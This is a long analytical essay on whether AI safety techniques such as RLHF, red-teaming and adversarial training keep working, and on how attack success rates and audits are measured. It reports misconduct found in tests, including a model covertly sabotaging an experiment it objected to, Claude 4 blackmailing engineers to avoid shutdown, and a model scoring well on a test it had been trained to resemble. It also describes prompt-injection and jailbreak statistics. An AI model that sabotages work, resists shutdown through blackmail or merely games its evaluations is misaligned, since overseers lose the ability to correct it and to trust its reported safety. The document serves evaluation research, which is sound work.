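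Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blamed test contamination, meaning that the model's original training data included test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, neither completed any. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results on these, while random rewards gave no reliable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which examines the layers of Qwen models, also links the gains to stored answers.

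Some of the gain may not have been useful learning. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model scored much better without the official chat format, and that random-reward training mostly brought its score up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar point about several such results, arguing that reinforcement learning should at least beat good prompting, which requires no training.

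But contamination probably doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report such gains in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen model. They also calculate that the clipping effect is too small to teach a model anything. They think stronger models benefit because they write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random. They note, however, that Oertell and colleagues found no consistent gains from random rewards and sometimes found losses.

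*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the role of the model itself. The team compared two saved versions of one OLMo2 model, one from the end of its main training on web text and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on selected, more task-focused material. Both versions learned from the same written answers with the same random rewards. They ran this comparison 16 times with answers from the earlier version and 16 times with answers from the later one, then tested the resulting models on newly generated mathematics problems.

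| Who wrote the answers | Average gain of the earlier version | Average gain of the later version |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier version** | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| **Later version** | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more from both sets of answers. The answers and rewards were identical, so they can't explain the difference between the two columns, and memorised answers are an unlikely explanation because the problems were new. Individual runs varied widely, with one taking the later version from 13.5% to 80.0%, so the averages are a better guide than the most impressive result.

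Mao and colleagues also found two OLMo versions that each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, calls the cause of the random-reward gains an open question because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. Contamination probably explains much of the effect on MATH-500, and something else must explain Mao and colleagues' results. But every explanation except pure clipping or scoring artefacts relies heavily on what the model had learned beforehand, and even clipping can only help by strengthening a useful habit the model already has.

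### Credit for the wrong part

These experiments suggest two ways that a claim that a technique has survived can be wrong. Developers may keep every step of the technique but lose its results because the new model lacks something the old one supplied. They may also change the steps, see equally good results and credit the technique, when the new model would have improved under almost any training.

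A control with meaningless rewards can help detect the second mistake. *Spurious Rewards*, in its summary for the 2026 ICML conference, recommends such controls for reinforcement learning in general. For RLHF, researchers could replace the reward model's scores with random numbers and ask people to compare the resulting answers with those from normal training. If people liked both equally, the preferences used in training could hardly explain RLHF's results.

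That outcome seems unlikely for RLHF as a whole. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, a model that initially scored 91.8 on safety scored 93.4 after training on Anthropic's preference data, but 67.3 after training with the same algorithm on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers compare chatbots. What the preferences reward clearly matters for safety. It may matter less for abilities that the model already has and that training only needs to bring out.

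### Limits of testing one part at a time

How much one part contributes can depend on the other parts. In Engstrom and colleagues' table, the coding details add 557 points to PPO on Walker but only 259 to TRPO. On Humanoid, they add 132 to PPO and 444 to TRPO.

The answer can also depend on the model being trained. When Ivison and colleagues used the broader set of prompts with their largest reward model, the average score fell by 0.4 points for the model based on Llama 2. For one based on Llama 3, it fell by 6.9 points, mostly because reasoning, coding and truthfulness got much worse. They describe the trends on the two models as similar, which is hard to reconcile with the larger drop, though a single bad training run might explain that drop.

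Parts that do the same job are especially easy to misjudge. If continuous feedback and the drift penalty both keep the reward model reliable, removing either one alone might do little harm, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination would reveal the overlap, but nine optional parts have 512 combinations. Even with small simulated robots, Engstrom and colleagues had the resources to test all combinations of only four of their nine details.

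An ablation also shows effects only on what the researchers measure. Training on the Chatbot Arena votes made the model better at following instructions but much less safe, so someone who tested only instruction following would have approved the data.

Developers of the most capable models now rarely publish ablations of their post-training, though OpenAI did report InstructGPT results with and without the extra training on ordinary text. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from much smaller open models, and the OLMo experiments are a reason to be careful about assuming that a larger model would respond the same way.

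## Comparing what red-teaming meant in 2020 with what it means now

RLHF changes a model, so people can judge the technique by how the model behaves afterwards. Red-teaming only tests a system, and developers still have to fix the problems that testers find. After a workshop on AI testing, CSET (2025) wrote that red-teaming "does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it".

For red-teaming, "still works" therefore has to mean that it finds the failures that matter, before they cause harm, at a cost developers can afford. It can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Testers might find ten thousand rude replies but miss a way to steal customers' data, or find it a month after release. A report of no weaknesses is also hard to interpret, because red-teaming can't prove that none exist. If testers find fewer failures each year, the systems may be getting safer or the testers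 may be falling behind.

### From war games to AI companies

In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop war game in which blue pieces represented its own forces and red pieces the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* traces red teaming from this game, through American simulations of the Cold War, to the National Security Agency, which pioneered red teams for classified computer systems in the 1980s. After September 2001, security red teams increasingly tested buildings and staff as well as software.

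Military red teams also took on a job that involves no attack. A US Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions behind their own side's plans, so they could see how a plan might fail before anyone carried it out.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and colleagues (2020) recommended that organisations developing AI run red team exercises and share their tools and best practices. They defined red teaming broadly, as any organised search for weaknesses in "a plan, organization, or technical system". They argued that developers often fail to foresee the risks of what they build, and that people who didn't build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker. They also suggested forming a community of red-teamers from several companies, but warned that if everyone tested in the same way, the results could give false reassurance.

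2020 is an awkward starting point because Brundage and colleagues were mostly describing what should happen, whereas the history of RLHF begins with a procedure and its results. A growing number of AI companies had red teams, and Microsoft hired someone to lead its own in 2020, according to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*. But best practices were "generally in their early stages", and few AI developers had expertise in threat modelling.

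### Two experiments in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a language model as the attacker. Earlier researchers had relied on people to write test questions, which was expensive and limited the number and variety of questions. The model wrote half a million questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots then marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

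They then used reinforcement learning to reward the questioner for drawing out offensive replies, with a drift penalty like the one in RLHF. With the weakest penalty, the rate of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the same word because the questioner kept exploiting one weakness. With a stronger penalty, its questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human testers. A count of failures is therefore a poor measure of how many different faults a tester has found.

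Perez and colleagues presented their method as a complement to human testing. Of the human testers' questions, 36% were offensive, compared with 2.3% of the model-written questions in the first experiment, so people and models seem to try different kinds of questions. The questioner, the chatbot and the classifier were all versions of one model, Gopher, so nothing in the process would have exposed a blind spot they shared. The team warned that biases in the questioner or the classifier could hide failures.

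Later that year, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) described a large effort in which Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. They made 38,961 attempts. At each turn they picked the more harmful of two possible replies, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Anthropic let them decide what "harmful" meant.

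Anthropic also used the workers' choices to train a preference model that scores how harmless a reply is, then used that model to make the assistant safer. Nearly half of the attempts, 17,739, targeted a single version of the assistant because Anthropic needed the data for this purpose.

The team compared assistants with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, in four types:

- a plain language model, shown one example of a conversation
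- a model shown 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- a model that wrote 16 replies, from which the preference model picked the two least harmful
- a model trained with RLHF

The paper's abstract reports that the RLHF assistants became harder to red-team as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. That result is based on the preference model's scores. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type. Because RLHF had trained the assistants to score well on a preference model, the larger ones may have been safer, or only better at getting high scores.

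The workers' ratings aren't fully reliable either. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and judged whether the attempt had succeeded. Their agreement with one another and with the original worker was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. So the evidence that RLHF made larger models harder to red-team is weaker than the abstract suggests.

This kind of testing was cheap. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, and at those rates the whole collection would have cost roughly $58,000 to $74,000. But its coverage was limited, with about 50 people making 80% of the attempts. The models had learned partly from computer code, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to misuse their coding ability. They also couldn't tell whether the workers knew enough to judge an answer about weapons or drugs. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found kinds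 of failure that the workers' data didn't include.

### DEF CON and the official definitions

Anthropic's paper helped bring about the DEF CON event of August 2023. AI Village, which had the idea for the event, sent the paper to the conference to explain its plan. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models on 21 topics, including cybersecurity, misinformation and human rights, according to the organisers' summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Participants had 50 minutes each and didn't know whose model they were testing, as Crouse (2023) reported in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*.

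People then graded the conversations that participants submitted as successes. ITPro Today reported that participants made 2,702 submissions and that graders accepted 76% of those on faulty maths, 61% on geographic misinformation and 45% on legal misinformation. These percentages cover only the conversations that participants thought worth submitting, so they don't show how often the models failed. The models were also difficult to compare, because some companies had supplied models with little safety training, others had supplied complete services with extra safety layers, and the published data didn't identify the company.

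The most successful approaches were hard to distinguish from ordinary use, so testers can find some failures without thinking like attackers, and users may run into them by accident.

A year later, the second DEF CON event had a stricter standard for findings and handled them differently. Participants tested one model, OLMo, and a flaw counted only if it departed significantly from the behaviour described in the model's documentation. They also had to show that the failure was statistically likely, since a model's replies vary from one try to the next. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how a panel that included OLMo's safety staff judged the reports, paid cash bounties and decided on changes to the documentation.

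Between the two events, red-teaming entered American policy. An executive order of October 2023 defined it as a structured testing effort "to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". This wording is close to that of 2020 but omits plans and organisations. The order's examples of what testers should look for were harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and the risk of misuse. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) point out that the order did not specify who should take part, what resources they should have or how anyone should report the results.

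Definitions also differ on whether red-teaming includes fixing the model. Ganguli and colleagues included both searching for harmful replies and changing the model so that it stops giving them, so the DEF CON participants did only half of what they meant by the term. CSET's definition treats the repair as a separate job.

American policy changed in January 2025 with the order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, but red-teaming still appears in official plans. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to disclose their adversarial testing, as Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. In the United States, companies that join a voluntary framework under a 2026 order may face closer questions about their red-teaming results, according to the Congressional Research Service's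 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Testers and targets since 2025

Much current research automates both writing the test prompts and judging the replies. *What Counts as Attack Success* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. To decide whether an attempt had succeeded, 39 used a classifier, 35 used a language model and 13 used people; some used more than one of these. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

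Wan and colleagues then applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 replies. The judges all agreed on 928 of them, including 918 that none counted as a success. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that a human annotator considered successful attacks. One member of the team did all the human labelling, so another person might have labelled some replies differently. Even so, the judges disagreed more often about successful attacks than about failed ones, which is one reason why success rates from different papers aren't directly comparable.

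Automation also makes it harder to distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking, in which every model gets a standard set of tests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes this blurring as a source of confusion about what red-teaming is. The automated auditing that Leike described also differs from the older practice in that it involves no malicious user.

The targets of red-teaming have changed too, as have the harms it tests for. In Singapore's first official red-teaming challenge, in 2024, participants from nine Asian countries tested language models for biased stereotypes. In the second, which kept the name, more than 80 people from 14 countries tested whether apps built on such models leak data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026).

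Older forms continue alongside these, including Anthropic's tests with crowd workers and Microsoft's attacks on complete products. A participant in *Organization Matters* thought traditional red-teaming needed more physical and hardware expertise, while the newer kind relied mainly on intelligence and computing power.

The table compares seven versions of the practice.

| | Who attacks | What they attack | Access | Harm | What counts as a finding | What happens next |
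|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computer-security red team** | Professionals acting as an enemy | Networks, buildings and staff | Whatever they can gain | Intrusion, theft or damage | A way past the defences | The organisation repairs its defences |
| **Recommendation of 2020** | Dedicated teams, perhaps shared between companies | Plans, organisations and technical systems | Left open | Safety and security risks | A flaw or vulnerability | Developers fix it and share lessons |
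| **Language model as tester, 2022** | A language model | One chatbot | Questions and replies | Mainly offensive replies; also leaked data | A classifier's verdict | Suggested repairs |
| **Crowdworkers, 2022** | 324 paid workers | Twelve versions of an assistant | Conversation, with two replies per turn | Whatever the worker thought harmful | The worker's rating or a preference model's score | Safety training; a public data set |
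| **DEF CON, 2023** | 2,244 attendees | Eight models, some with safety layers | 50 minutes of conversation | 21 set topics | A human grader's acceptance | Disclosure after six months |
| **DEF CON, 2024** | Attendees | One model and its documentation | Prompts sent through a testing program | Behaviour that departs from the documentation | Evidence that the failure is likely to recur | Bounties and revised documentation |
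| **Automated auditing, 2025** | An AI system | Anthropic's models | Simulated situations | Misconduct by the model itself | An AI judge's verdict | Evidence about alignment; repairs by staff |

### Complaints that the practice is too narrow and too vague

CSET objected in 2023 that a focus on prompts leaves out attacks on the software around a model, as well as AI systems that don't take instructions in ordinary language. After the next DEF CON, CSET (2024) reported that "AI red-teaming" had widely become shorthand for "prompt-based adversarial testing". Most attendees with a security background still took "red-teaming" to mean breaking into networks. Not everyone narrowed the term. Google had described tests for model theft, and NVIDIA used tabletop exercises to rehearse failures.

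*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* makes a related complaint that testers examine models but neglect the systems and organisations around them. It proposes red-teaming at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. At the first stage, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. That question is of little use to a company that calls in testers after the model is finished. Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people and observed three public events, add that the public gets to test only systems that companies have already built.

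Feffer and colleagues complain that red-teaming is vaguely defined. They examined six well-known exercises, mostly by AI companies, and 104 research papers, and found no agreement on who should test, what access testers should have, which risks they should test for or what kind of report they should produce. Two of the six exercises lasted six or seven months before release, while crowdworkers typically had less than an hour per task and tended to choose harms that were quick to produce. Companies published examples of the harmful behaviour in only half of the cases. Testers found problems in all six exercises, but none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model.

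That last fact may mean that developers repaired enough to make release reasonable, or that they intended to release the model whatever the testers found. Outsiders usually can't tell which, because companies often left out the details of their repairs. This is why Feffer and colleagues warn that red-teaming verges on "security theater" when companies offer it as an answer to every worry about safety.

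Critics call red-teaming both too narrow and too vague. Both criticisms can be right, because official definitions are broad while most actual tests are narrow.

### In defence of a broad term

Red-teaming is supposed to find failures that developers didn't expect, so there is a good case for not defining it too tightly. A definition from early 2022 might have covered only offensive replies from chatbots, which would have excluded Singapore's tests for leaks from apps and the audits of how models behave under temptation. When reviewers sorted some of Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming attempts into 20 categories, "Other" was common, which suggests that a fixed list of harms would have missed a lot even then.

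CSET accepts that some ambiguity is natural in a practice that is still developing and that borrowed its terms from fields that don't quite match. Despite their criticism, Feffer and colleagues think red-teaming may be a valuable "big-tent idea". *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) finds that AI red-teaming "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation" but that existing exercises mostly share the aim of covering the whole range of harms a system could cause.

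This is a reasonable defence of the word, but it weakens the claim that the technique survived. If testers have to change their methods whenever the risks change, their success against the old risks is limited evidence about the new ones. A method that found rude replies in 2022 has no track record of finding leaks from an app that uses several online services.

A broad term does less damage when each exercise comes with its own specification. Feffer and colleagues list questions to answer before, during and after the tests, including which version of the model the team tested, what threat it had in mind, who was on the team, what they could access, and who will see the report. With those answers, people can compare two exercises without first agreeing on what red-teaming is.

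### The verdict on red-teaming

Red-teaming has not survived as a single technique under the strictest criterion, which requires the steps to be the same. The 2020 definition covered plans and organisations, while most later exercises consisted of sending prompts to a finished model. Even those exercises differ from one another in the tester, the judge and the standard for a finding. Network red-teaming continues in its own field, and some AI companies practise it too, but it is a different procedure from the one used at DEF CON.

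Judged by its objective, red-teaming has survived in part. It still finds failures, and in all six of Feffer and colleagues' cases it found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. It is less certain that red-teaming finds the failures that matter most, because many exercises tested only a model and testers often chose the easiest harms. Much of the testing happens before release, but there is little public evidence that it has delayed a release. Crowdworkers and automated testers seem affordable, but companies rarely publish what teams of experts cost.

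The reason red-teaming works has changed in some versions. The 2020 argument was that people outside a project, thinking like an enemy, notice what the builders missed. The crowds at DEF CON still worked this way. An automated tester built on the same model as its target lacks much of the outsider's view and relies instead on asking half a million questions. That may work better, but it needs its own evidence.

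Ganguli and colleagues, whose paper AI Village drew on, identify their closest predecessors as studies in which crowdworkers tried to get offensive replies from chatbots. Those studies came from research on language processing, but the term "red-teaming" came from computer security and the military. Decades of experience with network red teams therefore provide little evidence about tests that consist of prompts.

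## Checking whether the threat model or the measure has changed

A harder test can make a technique's reported results worse even if the technique works as well as before, and an easier test can hide a decline. Anyone comparing results from two dates therefore has to check what the technique was guarding against each time and how people counted its failures.

### From altered pixels to harmful answers

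Adversarial training is a defence that began with an unusually precise threat model. An image classifier may label a photo of a cat correctly, then call it guacamole after someone changes the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training creates such images during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018), which credits the idea to Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, gives the objective as

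min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>x′: D(x, x′) < α</sub> L(x′, y; θ)

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label and θ the network's adjustable numbers. The loss L is high when the network gets the label wrong. The inner part (max) searches for the altered image x′ with the highest loss, among those whose distance D from the original is less than α. The outer part (min) adjusts θ to make the loss on that image as low as possible. The limit α expresses the threat model as a single number. For colour photos it was often 8/255, which lets an attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

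*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories. The trained network labelled 50.0% of attacked images correctly when the attacker searched for the worst change in 7 steps, and 45.8% when the attacker used 20. By late 2018, the strongest published attacks had cut this to 44.71%. Guessing would give 10%, so the defence held up fairly well against stronger attackers who kept to the same limit on how much they could change an image.

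In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences that had recently appeared at leading conferences. The inventors had tried adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, but had not tried hard enough. The weaknesses found in 2020 had been there since the defences were published.

Researchers now use adversarial training on language models too, against people who try to get harmful answers out of them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that almost everything about the problem has changed:

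| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| **What the attacker may change** | Each pixel, by a small amount | Anything in the prompt, and sometimes the model itself |
| **What counts as success** | A wrong label | A harmful answer, with no formal definition of harm |
| **How attackers search** | Automatic methods that reliably find bad cases | Less efficient automatic search; human experts often did better |
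| **What researchers test** | A fixed network they can inspect | Often a commercial system that changes without notice |

The procedure has also changed, dropping the inner search that was the distinctive part of the original method. Nobody can search all possible prompts for the worst one, so developers mostly train on attacks they already know to work.

Rando and colleagues warn that the field made slow progress in a decade on the narrow image problem and could spend another decade on the broader one without achieving much. One of several objections they discuss is that researchers have finally turned to the real problem, since the pixel limit was always a stand-in for actual attackers. Another is that language models might be easier to protect, because a model only has to avoid certain content altogether, whereas an image classifier must still recognise real guacamole while rejecting images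 altered to pass for it. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.

They accept that newer models are probably harder to attack on average, but see little improvement in the worst case. Anthropic's July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5 suggest that the distinction still matters. The tests used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working. In coding tasks, 0.56% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 7.03% for Opus 4.8. But the attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios, and succeeded at least once in 13 of them against Opus 5, compared with 23 against Opus 4.8. The success rate per attempt fell by more than 90%, while the number of vulnerable scenarios fell by less than half. The attacker had also practised on earlier models, so the results may overstate Opus 5's resistance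 to attack.

"Adversarial training worked on images and failed on language models" is a poor summary of one technique's decline because it combines two threat models and two procedures. A related method's poor performance on prompts doesn't make the results on images any worse, but those results offer little reassurance to someone whose problem is prompts.

### Attempts, goals and judges

Even when two studies share a threat model, their attack success rates may not be comparable. The number of attempts makes the most dramatic difference. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

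1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each attempt at an attack independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup> = 1 − 0.366, or about 63%. One tester can therefore report 1% and another 63% for the same model and attack.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a published comparison with this fault. Researchers tested a new attack on Llama 2 that varies the settings controlling how it picks its words. For each harmful request, they generated 8 answers at each of 49 settings, selected the most harmful-looking of the 392, and reported an 89% success rate. A rival attack scored 31% with only one answer per request. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

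The critics then put plain harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each. They set the model to give very random answers but used no other trick, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of 17 sophisticated attacks, with about 50 tries each, had reported 88% for the best attack and less than 60% for most. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the success of some of those attacks may have come from repeated tries.

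Using the formula to convert published rates to the same number of attempts usually fails, because some goals are much harder to achieve than others. Suppose half the goals have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. The average is 1%, so the formula predicts that a tester will achieve 63% of the goals within 100 attempts, but the actual figure is about 43%. Real figures show the same pattern. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from the one-attempt rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

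Counting successful attempts and counting scenarios with a successful attack can give opposite results. When Anthropic added a safeguard to another model, Claude Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts in the coding test fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 8 to 11. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, but a developer who published only one of them could report either an improvement or a setback.

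The attack success rate also depends on which requests are tested. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about tips for using adult dating apps. A model that answers it is behaving properly under any reasonable reading of the companies' rules, but the answer still adds to the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* also checked that set's ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. Answering would clearly violate the policy in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two, so a high success rate in that category is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

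Finally, someone or something has to judge the answers. If α is now the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

Two equally safe models can have different measured attack success rates even when the judge is equally accurate on both. For example, attacks might succeed half the time against each model, and the judge might label about 80% of each model's answers correctly. If the judge catches 76% of the successful attacks on the first model and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, the measured rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the successes on the second and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, the measured rate is 60%, and the second model looks much less safe.

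Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. In one study that *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites, an attack's measured success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

Attack success rates also depend on what the model is doing, so a single rate for Claude Opus 4.6 would mean very little. VentureBeat reported that prompt injections against it failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

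### Game scores, win rates and audits

People have judged RLHF by three kinds of measure. In 2017 the measure was mainly a game's score, which the game calculates. A score of 5,000 in an unchanged Atari game means the same for any player in any year. Results from 2017 and 2026 would therefore be directly comparable, but hardly anyone now uses RLHF to play Atari.

A win rate, such as InstructGPT's 85% against GPT-3, depends on the opponent. If raters keep the same preferences and choose each new model over its predecessor 70% of the time, the reported figure stays at 70% while the models keep improving. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the odds multiply, so the third model would beat the first with odds of (7/3)<sup>2</sup>, or 49 to 9, a win rate of 84%. If the fourth model then beats the third only 55% of the time, a chart of win rates will fall from 70% to 55%, even though the fourth model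 is the best so far.

Automated audits measure how often a model misbehaves. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) ran each of its scenarios 20 times per model. In one fictional scenario, the model works on a research project at an AI company and has objected to the next experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one, and ten other models never acted covertly.

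Lynch and colleagues advise against using such rates to rank models. They refined the scenario by testing it on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a slightly different version might have produced failures in others. Twenty runs is also so few that, by their method for error bars, a model with no failures could still have a true failure rate of up to 16%.

A model can do well with raters and badly in an audit even if its training still does what it used to do as effectively as before. Something like this happened with Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mostly blame a gap in the safety training. The great majority of the data was standard RLHF data from chats, which had no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. This was enough when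 people mainly chatted with models, but not once a model could read a company's email and send messages.

In this case, the new measure exposed a real weakness. Developers had given the models a new kind of work, and the old training data did not prepare them for it. This doesn't mean that RLHF on chats had stopped working for chats, but the blackmail was still a failure, even though the old test didn't cover it. The models improved faster on the tests of autonomous behaviour when the team made a modest change to the data, adding tool descriptions to some of the training chats even though the tasks never required tools.

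### A crossed comparison

The best way to separate a change in the technique from a change in the test is to run both techniques on both tests. Here is an example with invented failure rates:

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| **Old technique** | 5% | 45% |
| **New technique** | 1% | 20% |

Published reports usually contain only two of these four numbers, because each team runs the test that is current at the time. The old report gives the old technique a failure rate of 5%, and the new report gives the new technique a rate of 20%. The new technique does better on both tests, cutting failures from 5% to 1% on the old test and from 45% to 20% on the new one. The reported rate rose because the new test is much harder for both techniques, but a reader with only the two published numbers would conclude that the technique had become four times worse.

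How much of the 15-point rise came from each change depends on the order in which the changes are counted. If the test changes first, failures rise by 40 points, from 5% to 45%, and the new technique then removes 25. If the technique changes first, failures fall by 4 points and the harder test then adds 19. It is usually enough to know that the technique improved and the test became harder, which both calculations show.

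The table can also show the reverse. If the top row is 5% and 1% and the bottom row is 8% and 2%, the headline result improves from 5% to 2%, but the new technique is worse on both tests. If the new technique is better on one test and worse on the other, neither technique is better overall, and people have to decide which threat they care about more.

Both techniques have to start from the same model. Otherwise a more capable model, rather than a better technique, may explain the gap between the rows. Each cell also needs enough trials. With 100 per cell, the difference between 5% and 1% is five failures against one, which could easily be luck.

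### Training that resembles the test

The 1% in the bottom left cell is the least trustworthy number in the table, because the developers of the new technique knew about the old test. Kutasov and colleagues show how much knowing the test can matter. They generated thousands of scenarios resembling their tests, in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it by acting unethically, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the AI chose not to. Before this training, the model misbehaved in 22% of test runs.

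| Training data | Failures on the test |
|---|---|
| **None of these data** | 22% |
| **About 30 million tokens of answers that resist temptation** | 15% |
| **Similar scenarios, with answers that also reason about ethics** | About 3% |
| **The same approach with about 85 million tokens** | About 1% |
| **3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas** | About the same as the row above |

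On the test alone, the last two rows would rank equally. Kutasov and colleagues also ran separate automated audits, covering situations unlike the training scenarios. In those audits, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour, but training on the advice data did, even though that dataset was a small fraction of the size and consisted of ordinary conversations in which the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma.

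Agentic misalignment was earlier reported to have fallen to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic had trained that model on scenarios resembling the test. According to Kutasov and colleagues, in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained without such scenarios. The near-zero figure was accurate for the blackmail test, but it overstated how well the model had learned to behave. Lynch and colleagues also acknowledge the progress on the original blackmail tests, but describe new scenarios in which leading models still fail.

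A newer model can also have an advantage on an old test without deliberate training, because its training data may include descriptions of the test. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. This is rarely possible when comparing a 2026 model with a 2023 one.

The new test can be unfair to the old technique for a similar reason. Testers often build a test from attacks that beat the systems available at the time, so those systems are almost bound to do badly on it. For example, Anthropic's system card compares several companies' models on a set of prompt injections from a public competition. It warns that the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable, because competitors had developed their attacks partly against that model. The 45% in the invented table could be inflated in this way.

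A third test helps with both problems, provided that nobody used it to develop either technique or built it by attacking either one. If the new technique also does better on this test, the improvement is probably real.

### Saturated tests and missing models

A crossed comparison needs an old test that still distinguishes between models. When every recent model scores close to perfect, the test is saturated, and the old-test column contains two numbers near zero. Anthropic had this problem with a prompt injection benchmark on which its models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. It retired the benchmark in 2026 and ran older models on the replacement to complete at least the new-test column.

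Allowing more attempts can also make a difference between models visible again. On the replacement benchmark, a single attack succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Opus 5. With 15 attempts, the rates were 5.5% and 2.0%, a gap of 3.5 percentage points instead of 0.3. A saturated test is still worth running occasionally, because a sudden failure would show that a new technique had lost something the old one provided. But a perfect score shouldn't count as further progress, particularly if the test is a fixed list of attacks that developers have had years to study.

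If the only available test is saturated, evaluators may have to report that they can't draw a conclusion. Anthropic tested whether a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training could run an online influence campaign. The score was in the range associated with one of the company's risk thresholds, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the people in it were simulated.

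A missing model is harder to work around. Companies withdraw old models and, as Rando and colleagues complain, change current ones without announcing it. If the old model's answers were saved, researchers can score them with the new judge to tell a change of judge from a change in behaviour. This requires records of every attempt and answer, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* notes that corrections are often impossible without them. Its team had to run new experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough.

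Saved answers don't help when the new test uses new prompts. If the old technique's specification is complete enough, researchers might then rebuild the technique and apply it to an open model. Otherwise, they can look for a model from the intervening years that has results on both tests. If that model scored better than the old model on the old test and worse than the new model on the new test, the new model is probably better than the old one. This inference is weak if the tests cover different kinds of behaviour, because the intermediate model may have been good at one kind and poor at the other.

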